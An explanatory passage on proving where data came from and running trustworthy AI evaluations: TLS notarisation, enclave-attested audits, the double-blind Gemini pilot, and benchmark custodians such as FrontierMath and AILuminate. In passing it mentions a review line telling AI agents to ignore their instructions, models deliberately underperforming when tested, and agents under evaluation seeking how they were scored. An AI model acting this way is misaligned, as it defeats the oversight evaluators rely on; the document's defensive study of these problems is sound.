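The reason lies in how TLS uses keys. At the start of the session, the bank proves its identity with a signature. Computing signatures for everything that follows would be slow, so the browser and the bank agree on shared secret keys and use those instead. The bank attaches to each message a short tag, which it calculates from the message and a shared key *k*:

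tag = MAC(*k*, message)

The browser recalculates the tag and compares it with the one it received. Elena knows that she did not write the message, so a correct tag means that it came from the bank. The lender can't be sure of this, because Elena's computer also holds *k*, so she can write "Balance: $21,200" and calculate a correct tag for it. A recording of the whole session, including the keys, therefore can't prove to the lender what the bank sent.

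A bank that wanted to help could sign its statements. PDFS does something similar for websites that supply data to blockchains. The site builds a hash tree over its data, publishes the root, and signs a file that links the root to the site, using the key behind its ordinary web certificate. With each update, it must prove that the new tree only adds to the old one, so it cannot change a past entry undetected. Another design, TLS-N, adds signatures to the TLS protocol. Both need the website's cooperation, and a bank has little reason to do this work to help a customer borrow from a competitor.

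### Splitting the key with a notary

DECO, which researchers at Cornell introduced in 2019, and TLSNotary, an older open-source project, need no change at the bank. They stop the user from holding the whole key while the session is under way. The prover here is Elena, and the verifier can be the lender or a notary, a third party that takes part in the session and later vouches for it. The details differ between the two systems, but in outline:

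1. Elena's computer and the notary jointly open the connection. Each ends up with a share of the session's secret keys, and neither share is any use alone. The bank sees one ordinary browser.
2. They use secure multiparty computation to prepare Elena's request, so the notary never sees her password.
3. The bank sends its encrypted reply. Elena commits to what she received.
4. Only then does the notary release its share. Elena can check the tags, and could now calculate new ones, but her commitment already fixes the reply.
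5. Elena reveals part of the page, or proves a statement about it in zero knowledge, for example that her pay averaged at least $2,400.

Step 3 must come before step 4, for much the same reason that an auditor draws test cases only after the developer has committed to a model.

A lender that acts as the verifier itself needs no notary, but a regulator who wasn't part of the session must then trust the lender about what the bank sent. TLSNotary's notary can instead sign a statement about the session without seeing the page, and Elena can show that statement to any lender that trusts the notary. DECO was designed with oracles in mind, where the oracle acts as the verifier and reports the result to a blockchain.

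The main remaining danger is that Elena colludes with the notary. Together they hold the whole key and can forge any page, so she should not choose the notary. A lender could require separate sessions with two unrelated notaries, so that a forgery would succeed only if both were corrupt. The lender also relies on the companies that issue web certificates, because if one gave Elena a certificate in her bank's name, she could impersonate the bank.

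Letting Elena choose which text to reveal is another weak point. Suppose the page shows a balance of $212 and, further down, a savings target of $20,000. If she reveals only the number 20,000, the text is genuine but could be mistaken for her balance. The statement she proves therefore has to include the label beside the number, the account holder's name and the date.

### Genuine pages with false contents

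Even a perfect copy of the bank's page can mislead. A friend could send Elena $2,800 with the reference "March salary", and the bank would display those words as typed. She could borrow $5,000 in the morning, show her balance at noon and return the money in the evening, as an exchange can borrow coins for a proof of reserves. She may also repay her other loan from an account at another bank.

In the first case, the bank can vouch for the amount and date of the payment but not the reason for it. A signature from Elena's employer would be better evidence of her salary. For each fact, the lender has to ask which party was in a position to know it. The tampered weather sensor in Paris raises the same problem, since its readings would have passed every check described here.

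### Signing what an agent reads

AI agents, which take a series of actions with little supervision, gather much of their input themselves. Suppose the lender's agent fetches Elena's statement and her credit record before it decides. The lender could prove, in addition to the three lines above, that

- the prompt consists of the instructions, the statement and the bureau's reply, in that order and with nothing else;
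- the instructions carry the signature of the lender's compliance office, the statement that of the bank, and the reply that of the credit bureau.

Checking three signatures adds little to the work of proving a large model. Only the first condition would expose a hidden instruction. The bureau's signature must also cover Elena's identity and a random number the agent sent with its request. Otherwise the lender could reuse a genuine reply about somebody else, or an old one about Elena.

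Signatures are less help with ordinary web pages, because a site's owner often did not write everything on the page. A shop's signature would cover a customer's review, even if the customer had included a line telling AI agents to ignore their instructions. The page would be authentic, but an agent that obeyed everything on it because of the signature would be easier to attack.

Agent logs can also be incomplete. An append-only hash tree like the one in PDFS would stop an operator from deleting an entry after publishing the root, but the operator could still choose not to record an action. Outside services could expose some of these omissions by numbering their signed replies to each customer. For example, a log that contains replies 16 and 18 from the credit bureau but not reply 17 is missing an entry.

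The tools that companies use today mostly identify the software, not its inputs. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the standards for AI agents in April 2026. The only one they rated ready for production issues short-lived certificates to running programs after checking what they are, which they say "authenticates the container and not the content". A bank could use it to check that a request comes from the lender's server, but would learn nothing about the documents the agent had read. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, uses signatures to protect integrity but leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. MCP, a widely adopted protocol for connecting models to tools, excludes identity by design.

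According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, a signature made with it cannot show which of them acted. Permission is also hard to trace. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for delegated access, works well when Elena authorises one agent to read her account. But if that agent hands the task to a second, and the second to a third, the bank cannot use the standard to check the whole chain back to her.

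Prompts that people type are even harder to authenticate. A key in Elena's phone can sign her message to show that it came from the phone, but she may have pasted the text from a chatbot. A developer that wanted a log of realistic conversations for a test could buy 1,000 phones and have a script send prompts to its model from each one. Every prompt in the log would have a valid signature, and the signatures would come from 1,000 different devices. To expose the scheme, an auditor would need to know who owned the phones.

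## Evaluations run in sealed hardware

A processor's key can show which program ran. Auditors can use this to test a secret model on secret questions, which zero-knowledge proofs don't easily allow. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, points out that whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof has to see all the private data that goes into it. A developer that proves its own score therefore sees the questions, and the auditor can't reuse them to test the developer's next model. Enclaves, the sealed processor areas that Town Crier used to fetch data for blockchains, avoid this because each side can put in data that the other never sees.

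### How an enclave identifies its program

On current server chips, an enclave is usually a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The company that owns the server can shut the enclave down but should not be able to read or change its contents.

Remote attestation lets a person elsewhere check what the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

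1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the public key and a random number from the person asking.
3. The person checks that the signature traces back to a certificate from the chip's maker, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurements match the expected program.
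4. The person encrypts data with the public key from the report, so that only this enclave can read it.

The random number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old report.

A matching measurement shows that a known program is running, but not that the program is safe. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues stress in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that users need separate evidence of safety. If the program allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change it after the processor had signed the report. Both sides therefore need to read the source code and have a way to link it to the measurement. The usual method is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. A single honest person who gets a different file can then expose a substituted program. The chip's firmware is closed, so everyone has to trust the chip's maker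 for that layer.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete audit around such reports:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a test set.
2. An enclave starts from public software and publishes an attestation with its public key. The developer checks the attestation and sends the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the test program and test set.
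3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in an inner compartment, so that neither the model's code nor the auditor's can interfere with the rest of the software. It releases a single overall result.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the result, a hash of the model, and a hash of the test program and test set. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.
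5. Later, a user connects to a new enclave, into which the developer loads its model. The enclave stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Otherwise it answers the user's prompt, with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The hardware hides the questions from the developer and the model from the auditor, and neither party can swap its input unnoticed. If the auditor loads a harder test than the one the regulator approved, the hash in the log won't match the approved test's hash. If the developer serves customers a cheaper model, step 5 will fail. The user gets the signed statement with the answer, so there is no need to ask for a proof afterwards.

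The auditor has to load the questions into a new enclave for each run, so it can also count the developer's attempts.

If a model is too large for the enclave, the developer can first have another enclave compress it. The processor signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions, and the developer can then offer customers the full model based on a test of the compressed one. The statement shows that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

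### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon Web Services' Nitro Enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and rounded its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies).

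| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave run cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU run, but that ratio matches the run without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12 for the GPU). By their prices, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much.

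Sealing caused little of the delay. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower. Its cost doubled because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice as large, and most of the remaining gap comes from running a language model without a GPU.

The loss of 7.5 points on MMLU also came mainly from the compressed model and its settings. Outside the enclave, the same compressed model scored 52.6% in one run and 48.6% in another. The scoring program counted some answers as mistakes because it could not read their format. Excluding those answers raises the enclave's score to 57.4%, so here too the scoring rule affects the result more than many differences between models do.

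Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in enclave support to have an overhead "as small as 5×". They left that version for future work and noted that such GPUs could not yet be combined to run a larger model.

### Enclaves on GPUs in 2026

Neither limit applies any longer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on the same chip, about 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% for one with 30 billion. If the prototype's GPU run had been 17% slower, 100,000 tokens would have cost about 15 cents instead of 12.

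Newer chips lose less speed, at least when engineers configure them well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and found that the protection slowed the model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. They work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low figures, but they also report losses of 30–40% with poorly configured software. They did not test whether the protection holds. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs.

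The losses vary so much because the GPU calculates at full speed, while everything that passes between it and the main processor must be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one instruction took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a test with 181 instructions per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as without the protection. When the software recorded all 181 and sent them as a single batch, the step took 4% longer.

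This affects auditors who want to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs with the protection on. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the protection added 6.7% to the running time in normal use. It added 33.4% when a tool copied out the model's internal activity, because the tool prevented the software from batching its instructions. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company supplied the enclave platform. Even the 33.4% slowdown is acceptable for an occasional audit.

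Customers can't always make the check in step 5. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for using models over the internet, do not offer it, although both companies rent out enclaves. Even if a developer published an attested score, a customer on those services would have to trust that the model they were using was the one tested.

### Gemini on secret prompts

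Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its proprietary models in this way. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation, loaded prompts about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,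 frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure but do not report the model's scores. Most of them work at Google or at OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. They also had to solve a problem that Schnabl and colleagues treat only briefly. Both sides may want to hide some of their code as well as their data, but nobody should give unknown code access to a secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

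The pilot fell short of this design in ways that Trask and colleagues list openly:

- Some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted code that it could not fully inspect.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

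An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model under test, and it also checked the report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests, though less than if it had sent its prompts to Google's ordinary service. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June that customers of the Google service used in the pilot can have Intel verify the report instead.

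Trask and colleagues say the time people spend on legal agreements and code review has replaced the cost of computing as the main obstacle.

### Trusting a chip maker instead of mathematics

Attestation needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent enclaves below 10%, while even a proof with Sable takes dozens of times as long as running the model. An attestation report from AMD's enclaves is about 640 bytes, and a laptop can check it in 13 milliseconds, however long the test was.

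An enclave can also run ordinary software, so the developer does not have to rewrite the model in whole numbers. A test can include tools such as a code interpreter, which current proofs of inference do not cover. Web pages that an agent reads during the test would still come from outside the enclave.

In return, the verifier has to trust hardware. A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions and correct proof software. An attestation also depends on how the manufacturer designed and built the chip, who handled it on the way to the data centre, and whether anyone has extracted its key. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit during the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof would then fail to verify, but an enclave could sign the wrong result.

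In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that extract secrets from enclaves. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel still does not aim to protect against such attacks, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, so it matters who has physical access to the machine. As Russinovich and colleagues suggest, an auditor can reject reports from processors that are not known to be in a data centre it trusts. That data centre should not be the developer's.

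Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. Adding vendors makes it more likely that at least one result is reliable, but also makes a leak more likely. If there are three vendors, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised, leaving no reliable result, is 0.0125%. The chance that at least one is compromised, and could leak the model and the questions, is about 14%, up from 5% with a single vendor.

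### Six goals and a bad test set

The security goals in *Attestable Audits* concern the model, the software and the secrecy of the inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for schools in Brazil, but the test set consists of 500 prompts that adults wrote in English, 20 of them with the wrong label. The design could meet all six goals:

| Goal | What it requires | What the regulator learns about the chatbot's test |
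|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation contains hashes of the model's weights and code | Which model took the English test |
| Audit verifiability | The result is tied to an approved version of the audit | That the test was the approved one, wrong labels included |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test set stay secret | Nothing about the prompts |
| Transparency | Hashes of the software, model and audit are public, with the steps for building the software | A hash of the test set, which reveals none of its contents |
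| Statelessness | No session leaves traces for the next | That no earlier session affected this one |
| Output verifiability | Users can authenticate the model's answers | That an answer came from the model that took the English test |

None of the goals requires the prompts to resemble what Brazilian pupils type, or the labels to be right. Only step 1, where the auditor and the regulator agree on the test set, can assure either, and Schnabl and colleagues take that agreement as given. Their threat model covers people who tamper with the network or the machine, but not an auditor who writes a poor test.

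Confidentiality can make a poor test harder to discover. When a benchmark is public, outsiders find wrong answers in its key and complain. In this design, the developer gets one overall result and can't look up the questions its model supposedly failed. The auditor could open a random sample of questions after the test, but could not use them again. If 4% of the labels are wrong, as here, a sample of 50 would contain at least one wrong label about 87% of the time.

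The same applies to the Gemini pilot. In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons warns that AILuminate uses artificial prompts, not ones recorded from malicious or vulnerable people, and does not test long conversations. It also warns that the results are substantially uncertain because of the choice of prompts and errors by the models that judge the answers. AVERI avoided the last problem by having people judge the answers, but running the prompts in an enclave does not solve the others.

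Comparing hashes also can't detect a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, but a model can do this while using the same weights, and therefore having the same hash, as when it answers customers.

### Attesting a program and attesting data

Suppose the lender uses an enclave to test its model on the file that omits the 2,000 difficult loans. The processor signs a statement that an approved program ran on a model with hash *a* and a file with hash *b*, and found an accuracy of 95%. The statement is true, but the regulator learns no more about the loans from it than from the zero-knowledge proof.

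Measuring the program is useful because anyone, including the regulator, can read the source code, build the program and calculate the expected hash before the test. But the regulator can't calculate the hash of an honest loan file without the file. Russinovich and colleagues make a similar point about databases, where a hash can authenticate the contents if, for example, a trusted party supplied or signed the hash. For the lender's file, that party could be a credit bureau.

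An enclave can also compare lists that their owners won't show each other. The credit bureau could encrypt its own list of the lender's loans and send it to the enclave, and the lender could send its test file. A short program would match the two and report that 2,000 loans on the bureau's list were missing from the file and that every loan in the file was on the list. If the lender had invented 8,000 borrowers instead, the program would report 8,000 loans in the file that were not on the bureau's list. The regulator would learn this without seeing any customer's record. The result would be reliable only if the bureau had compiled its list from information that didn't come from the lender.

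A similar program could check whether an auditor's secret questions had leaked by searching a developer's training data for them. But the auditor has no independent list of that data, so a developer that had trained on the questions could load everything except the file containing them, and the program would find no match.

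## Test sets kept by an outside custodian

A developer can withhold files from a search for leaked test questions, so it is safer to keep the questions away from developers in the first place. A custodian, a party independent of the developer, does this by holding the test data and controlling access to it.

### How questions leak, and how much it matters

Published questions get into training data because developers collect text from the web in bulk. People copy questions onto forums and into code libraries, so a developer that excludes the original page may still train on a copy. MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, notes that even developers with a policy against training on test data struggle to keep it out. Questions can also leak during a test, because a model on a developer's servers receives each one as ordinary text. MLCommons' *What is the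 AILuminate benchmark?* warns that a developer that records this text may later train on it by accident.

To measure the effect, a tester needs two groups of equally hard questions, one leaked and one not. The closest recent comparison comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI runs. OpenAI paid for the problems and has the solutions to only some of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on each group:

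| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have done better on the first group in both rows. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3 the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true effect could be anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. On Tier 4 the model did worse on the first group, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. These results show no sign of a large leak, but they can't rule out a moderate one. To measure the effect to within five points, Epoch would need about 770 problems in each group, but the whole benchmark has fewer than 400.

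Comparisons of public and hidden questions often give bigger gaps, but they are harder to interpret. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on visual puzzles, reports that the winning program from a 2020 competition scored 39% on public puzzles and 17% on hidden ones. A newer entry scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the hidden ones. The public puzzles in that version were easier, so the 22-point gap isn't all due to the program's author having seen them. Singh and colleagues' experiment, in which training on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate, was better controlled, but it measured the effect of deliberate training on related material, not of an accidental leak.

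### FrontierMath and its funder

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, launched the benchmark in November 2024 with hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. The next month OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in January 2025:

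- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. It owned them and had the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set.
- Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch was finishing a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions.
- Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission only before the o3 announcement.

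Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was sponsoring the work, and promised to disclose funding and access from the start in future. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

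The economist Paul Romer thought the holdout set was inadequate. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted a test on problems "that no one at OpenAI had seen in advance", and pointed out that OpenAI would also own and see the statements of the 50 holdout problems. This is a serious weakness, because a developer that has only the statements can pay mathematicians to work out the answers. If each problem took a specialist two days, all 50 would take 100 working days, which a large company could easily afford.

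The terms for Tiers 1–3 still had this weakness in 2026, when OpenAI had all 290 private statements and 237 of the solutions. Tier 4 has better terms. OpenAI has 28 of its 48 private problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that Epoch holds out both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of those 20. But OpenAI's servers receive the text of the held-out problems whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model on them.

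OpenAI paid for the problems but may not have paid for the testing. In a post that Lightnews reproduces, Epoch says the UK AI Security Institute funds its evaluation work.

### ARC Prize's three sets

In the first two versions of ARC Prize's test, ARC-AGI, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version uses interactive games. ARC Prize sorts the tasks by who can see them:

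- Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them.
- ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. It sends them to the developers' servers under agreements that the developers will keep no data.
- Only a few trusted parties can see the private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to judge its prize competition.

The private set is safer because entrants hand over their programs, which run on the competition's own platform. Commercial developers would not normally hand over their best models, so ARC Prize has to send them the questions. It calls the set it sends "semi-private" because it accepts that some tasks may leak over time.

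The competition also guards against teams winning with a version that scored well by luck. In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) based the public standings on the semi-private set and the prizes on the private set. If a team kept whichever of its versions scored best on the semi-private set, any luck in that score did not carry over to the private set. Teams also had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

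ARC Prize takes money and computing credits from AI developers and publishes its donors' names. Under its rules, sponsors get no early access to hidden tasks and cannot delay a result. Staff and board members with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize publishes scores for models that are already public within 30 days of the test. Three outside academics review its methods but don't check every result.

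ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private sets to detect leaks. Models that have practised on the public tasks should score higher on them. If the gap between the two scores shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. The comparison becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that can solve nearly every task will have almost no gap.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

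AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous or illegal help. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons chose three main suppliers from more than 25 candidates to write the prompts. MLCommons required new prompts, took ownership of them, and barred suppliers from selling them to anyone else. It then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for official grades, and kept others in reserve.

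Developers can study the practice prompts, but MLCommons keeps the official ones secret. It also hides the details of the AI models that judge the answers, so that a developer can't use the same judges as a filter in its chatbot. After an official test, the developer gets a grade report but can't see which prompts its model failed.

Keeping the prompts secret matters a great deal at the top of the grading scale. An "Excellent" grade allows unsafe answers to at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000. A model that gives 18 unsafe answers misses that grade, but would reach it if its developer learned six of those prompts and fixed only the answers to them.

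The rules prohibit a developer from advertising a grade earned by a different version of the system, or from training the system to refuse only the topics on the test. MLCommons checks compliance partly through developers' own declarations, and can ban a system permanently. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also forbid anyone to publish results from the practice prompts. This stops developers from advertising a practice score as an official one, but it also stops researchers from publishing evidence of a suspicious gap between practice and official scores.

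Sponsors pay for AILuminate, and MLCommons let them include their systems in the first published results. MLCommons also tested systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Employees of Google and Meta helped design the benchmark, and one of the three chairs listed in the paper works at Google.

| | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | Expert mathematicians | Human puzzle writers | Mainly three paid suppliers |
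| Who holds them | Epoch AI, while OpenAI also has most of them | ARC Prize, and a few trusted parties for the private set | MLCommons |
| Who pays | OpenAI, for the problems | Individuals, foundations and AI developers | Sponsors, including companies that MLCommons may test |
| Who receives them during a test | The developer of the model | The developer (semi-private set) or the competition platform (private set) | Whoever hosts the chatbot |
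| What outsiders can check | 12 public problems and models' attempts at them | Public tasks, testing code and models' answers to public tasks | A tenth of the practice prompts, the testing software and the grades |

### What a custodian has to do

These cases suggest six duties:

1. Stay independent. A company under test should not own the questions or decide whether the custodian may reveal who paid for them.
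2. Keep the questions secret. Before a test, the developer should have neither the solutions nor the statements.
3. Record access. The custodian should log everyone who opens a question and every system that receives it.
4. Document sources. Auditors need to know who wrote each question, whether the writer used an AI model, and who else has a copy.
5. Correct errors. The custodian should list each change and rescore every model, not just the one whose developer complained.
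6. Replace used questions before too many developers have seen them.

The access log matters most after a leak, when the custodian has to work out which scores are still reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation in July had sought information about how they were scored. Access records must therefore cover the model as well as its developer. Theft is also a risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

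Rules on who writes test questions, and how, can help prevent a test from favouring one developer's model. If a supplier drafts questions with a developer's model, they may be unusually easy for that model. MLCommons asked suppliers to declare any use of a language model, and in April 2026 it announced a plan to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why. The plan would also let volunteers from member organisations write prompts. If those volunteers include a developer's staff, they will know some of the prompts that may be used to test their employer's model, so MLCommons would need to leave those prompts out when it tests that model.

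A test set wears out faster when each test reveals more of it. Suppose a custodian has 12,000 questions and draws 1,000 at random for each test, and a developer secretly records them all. After five tests, the developer will have seen about 35% of the pool. A model that can answer 70% of the questions on its own, and also knows the answers to all the recorded ones, would score about 81% on the sixth test. If the custodian retires every question after one use, the developer gains nothing from its recordings, but the pool runs out after 12 tests.

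Custodians also have to retire questions that have become too easy. ARC Prize brings out a new version of its test about once a year. MLCommons plans to decide prompt by prompt, using item response theory, the method behind standardised exams such as the SAT. In a common version, a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* falls close to zero, all models do about equally well on the question, and the custodian can drop it. The same calculation can help expose leaks, because a model that fails easy questions but correctly answers a batch of much harder ones may have seen that batch before.

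### Committing to the questions

A custodian that keeps its questions secret could change them after seeing the results. Suppose models A and B take a test of 500 questions. A gets 350 right (70%) and B gets 360 (72%). A custodian that favours A then discards 25 questions as "faulty". A got all of them wrong, and B got 18 right. On the remaining 475 questions, A scores 73.7% and B scores 72%, putting A ahead.

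A published commitment prevents the custodian from doing this unnoticed. Before the first test, the custodian publishes the scoring rule and the root of a hash tree over the questions and answers. An auditor who later sees the full set under a confidentiality agreement can recalculate the root and find the 25 questions missing from the final score. The custodian can also open questions one at a time as it retires them, so the public can check that each was in the original test.

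A custodian that has a good reason to change a question can publish a second root, tell the auditor which questions it changed and why, and report every model's score on both versions. The auditor can then confirm that nothing else changed.

A commitment does not show that the custodian picked fair questions or that it didn't give anyone an early copy. But making one takes very little work, and neither ARC Prize's testing policy nor MLCommons' 2026 plan mentions a commitment.

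### Errors that outsiders cannot see

Keeping a test set secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for outside critics to find errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported in June that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. If the answer key was wrong for all 147, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version.

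The errors had gone uncorrected for up to 19 months. OpenAI had most of the solutions during that time, so it had a better chance than its rivals of noticing them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the rankings stayed similar. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old benchmark therefore ranked the models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much mathematics they could do.

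Publishing a random sample of the questions is a partial remedy. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random 12 would include at least one faulty problem more than 99.8% of the time. Epoch has published 12, but a reader may need hours or days to find that one of the answers is wrong. AILuminate's prompts are much easier to read. If a random 1,200 of the 12,000 practice prompts are public and 4% of the pool is faulty, a careful reader can estimate that share to within about one percentage point. The estimate also applies to the official prompts because they come from the same pool.

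Reading a sample can also expose bias in what the questions cover, but the reader needs something to compare it with, such as prompts from chatbots in public use. MLCommons did not collect such prompts for the first version of AILuminate.

Another remedy is to ask questions whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a public test of 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Models have to write proofs that a computer can check, so there is no answer key to steal or get wrong. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, and these solutions could now leak into training data. Epoch AI therefore compares models' knowledge cutoffs with the solution dates, and in October it found that every model it had tested had a cutoff earlier than the first solution.

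A regulator could test a lender in a similar way. The lender would commit to its predictions for loans it makes this year, and the regulator would compare them with what borrowers repay. Nobody could leak the outcomes in advance, but the regulator might have to wait years for a result.

### Paid by the companies it tests

All three custodians take money from companies whose models they test or might test, and they depend on those companies for access. Epoch tested GPT-5.4 before its release, and a developer that disliked Epoch's results could refuse it early access next time. MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that several suppliers write the prompts, and that developers have little long-term reason to cheat. The last point is weak, given how hard developers worked to climb the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

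ARC Prize's rules are a better answer because they limit what a donor can get for its money. Several rival donors also help, because none can close the custodian down alone and each has a reason to complain if another gets favours. OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch was worse in both respects, because one company paid for the problems and got exclusive access to many of them.

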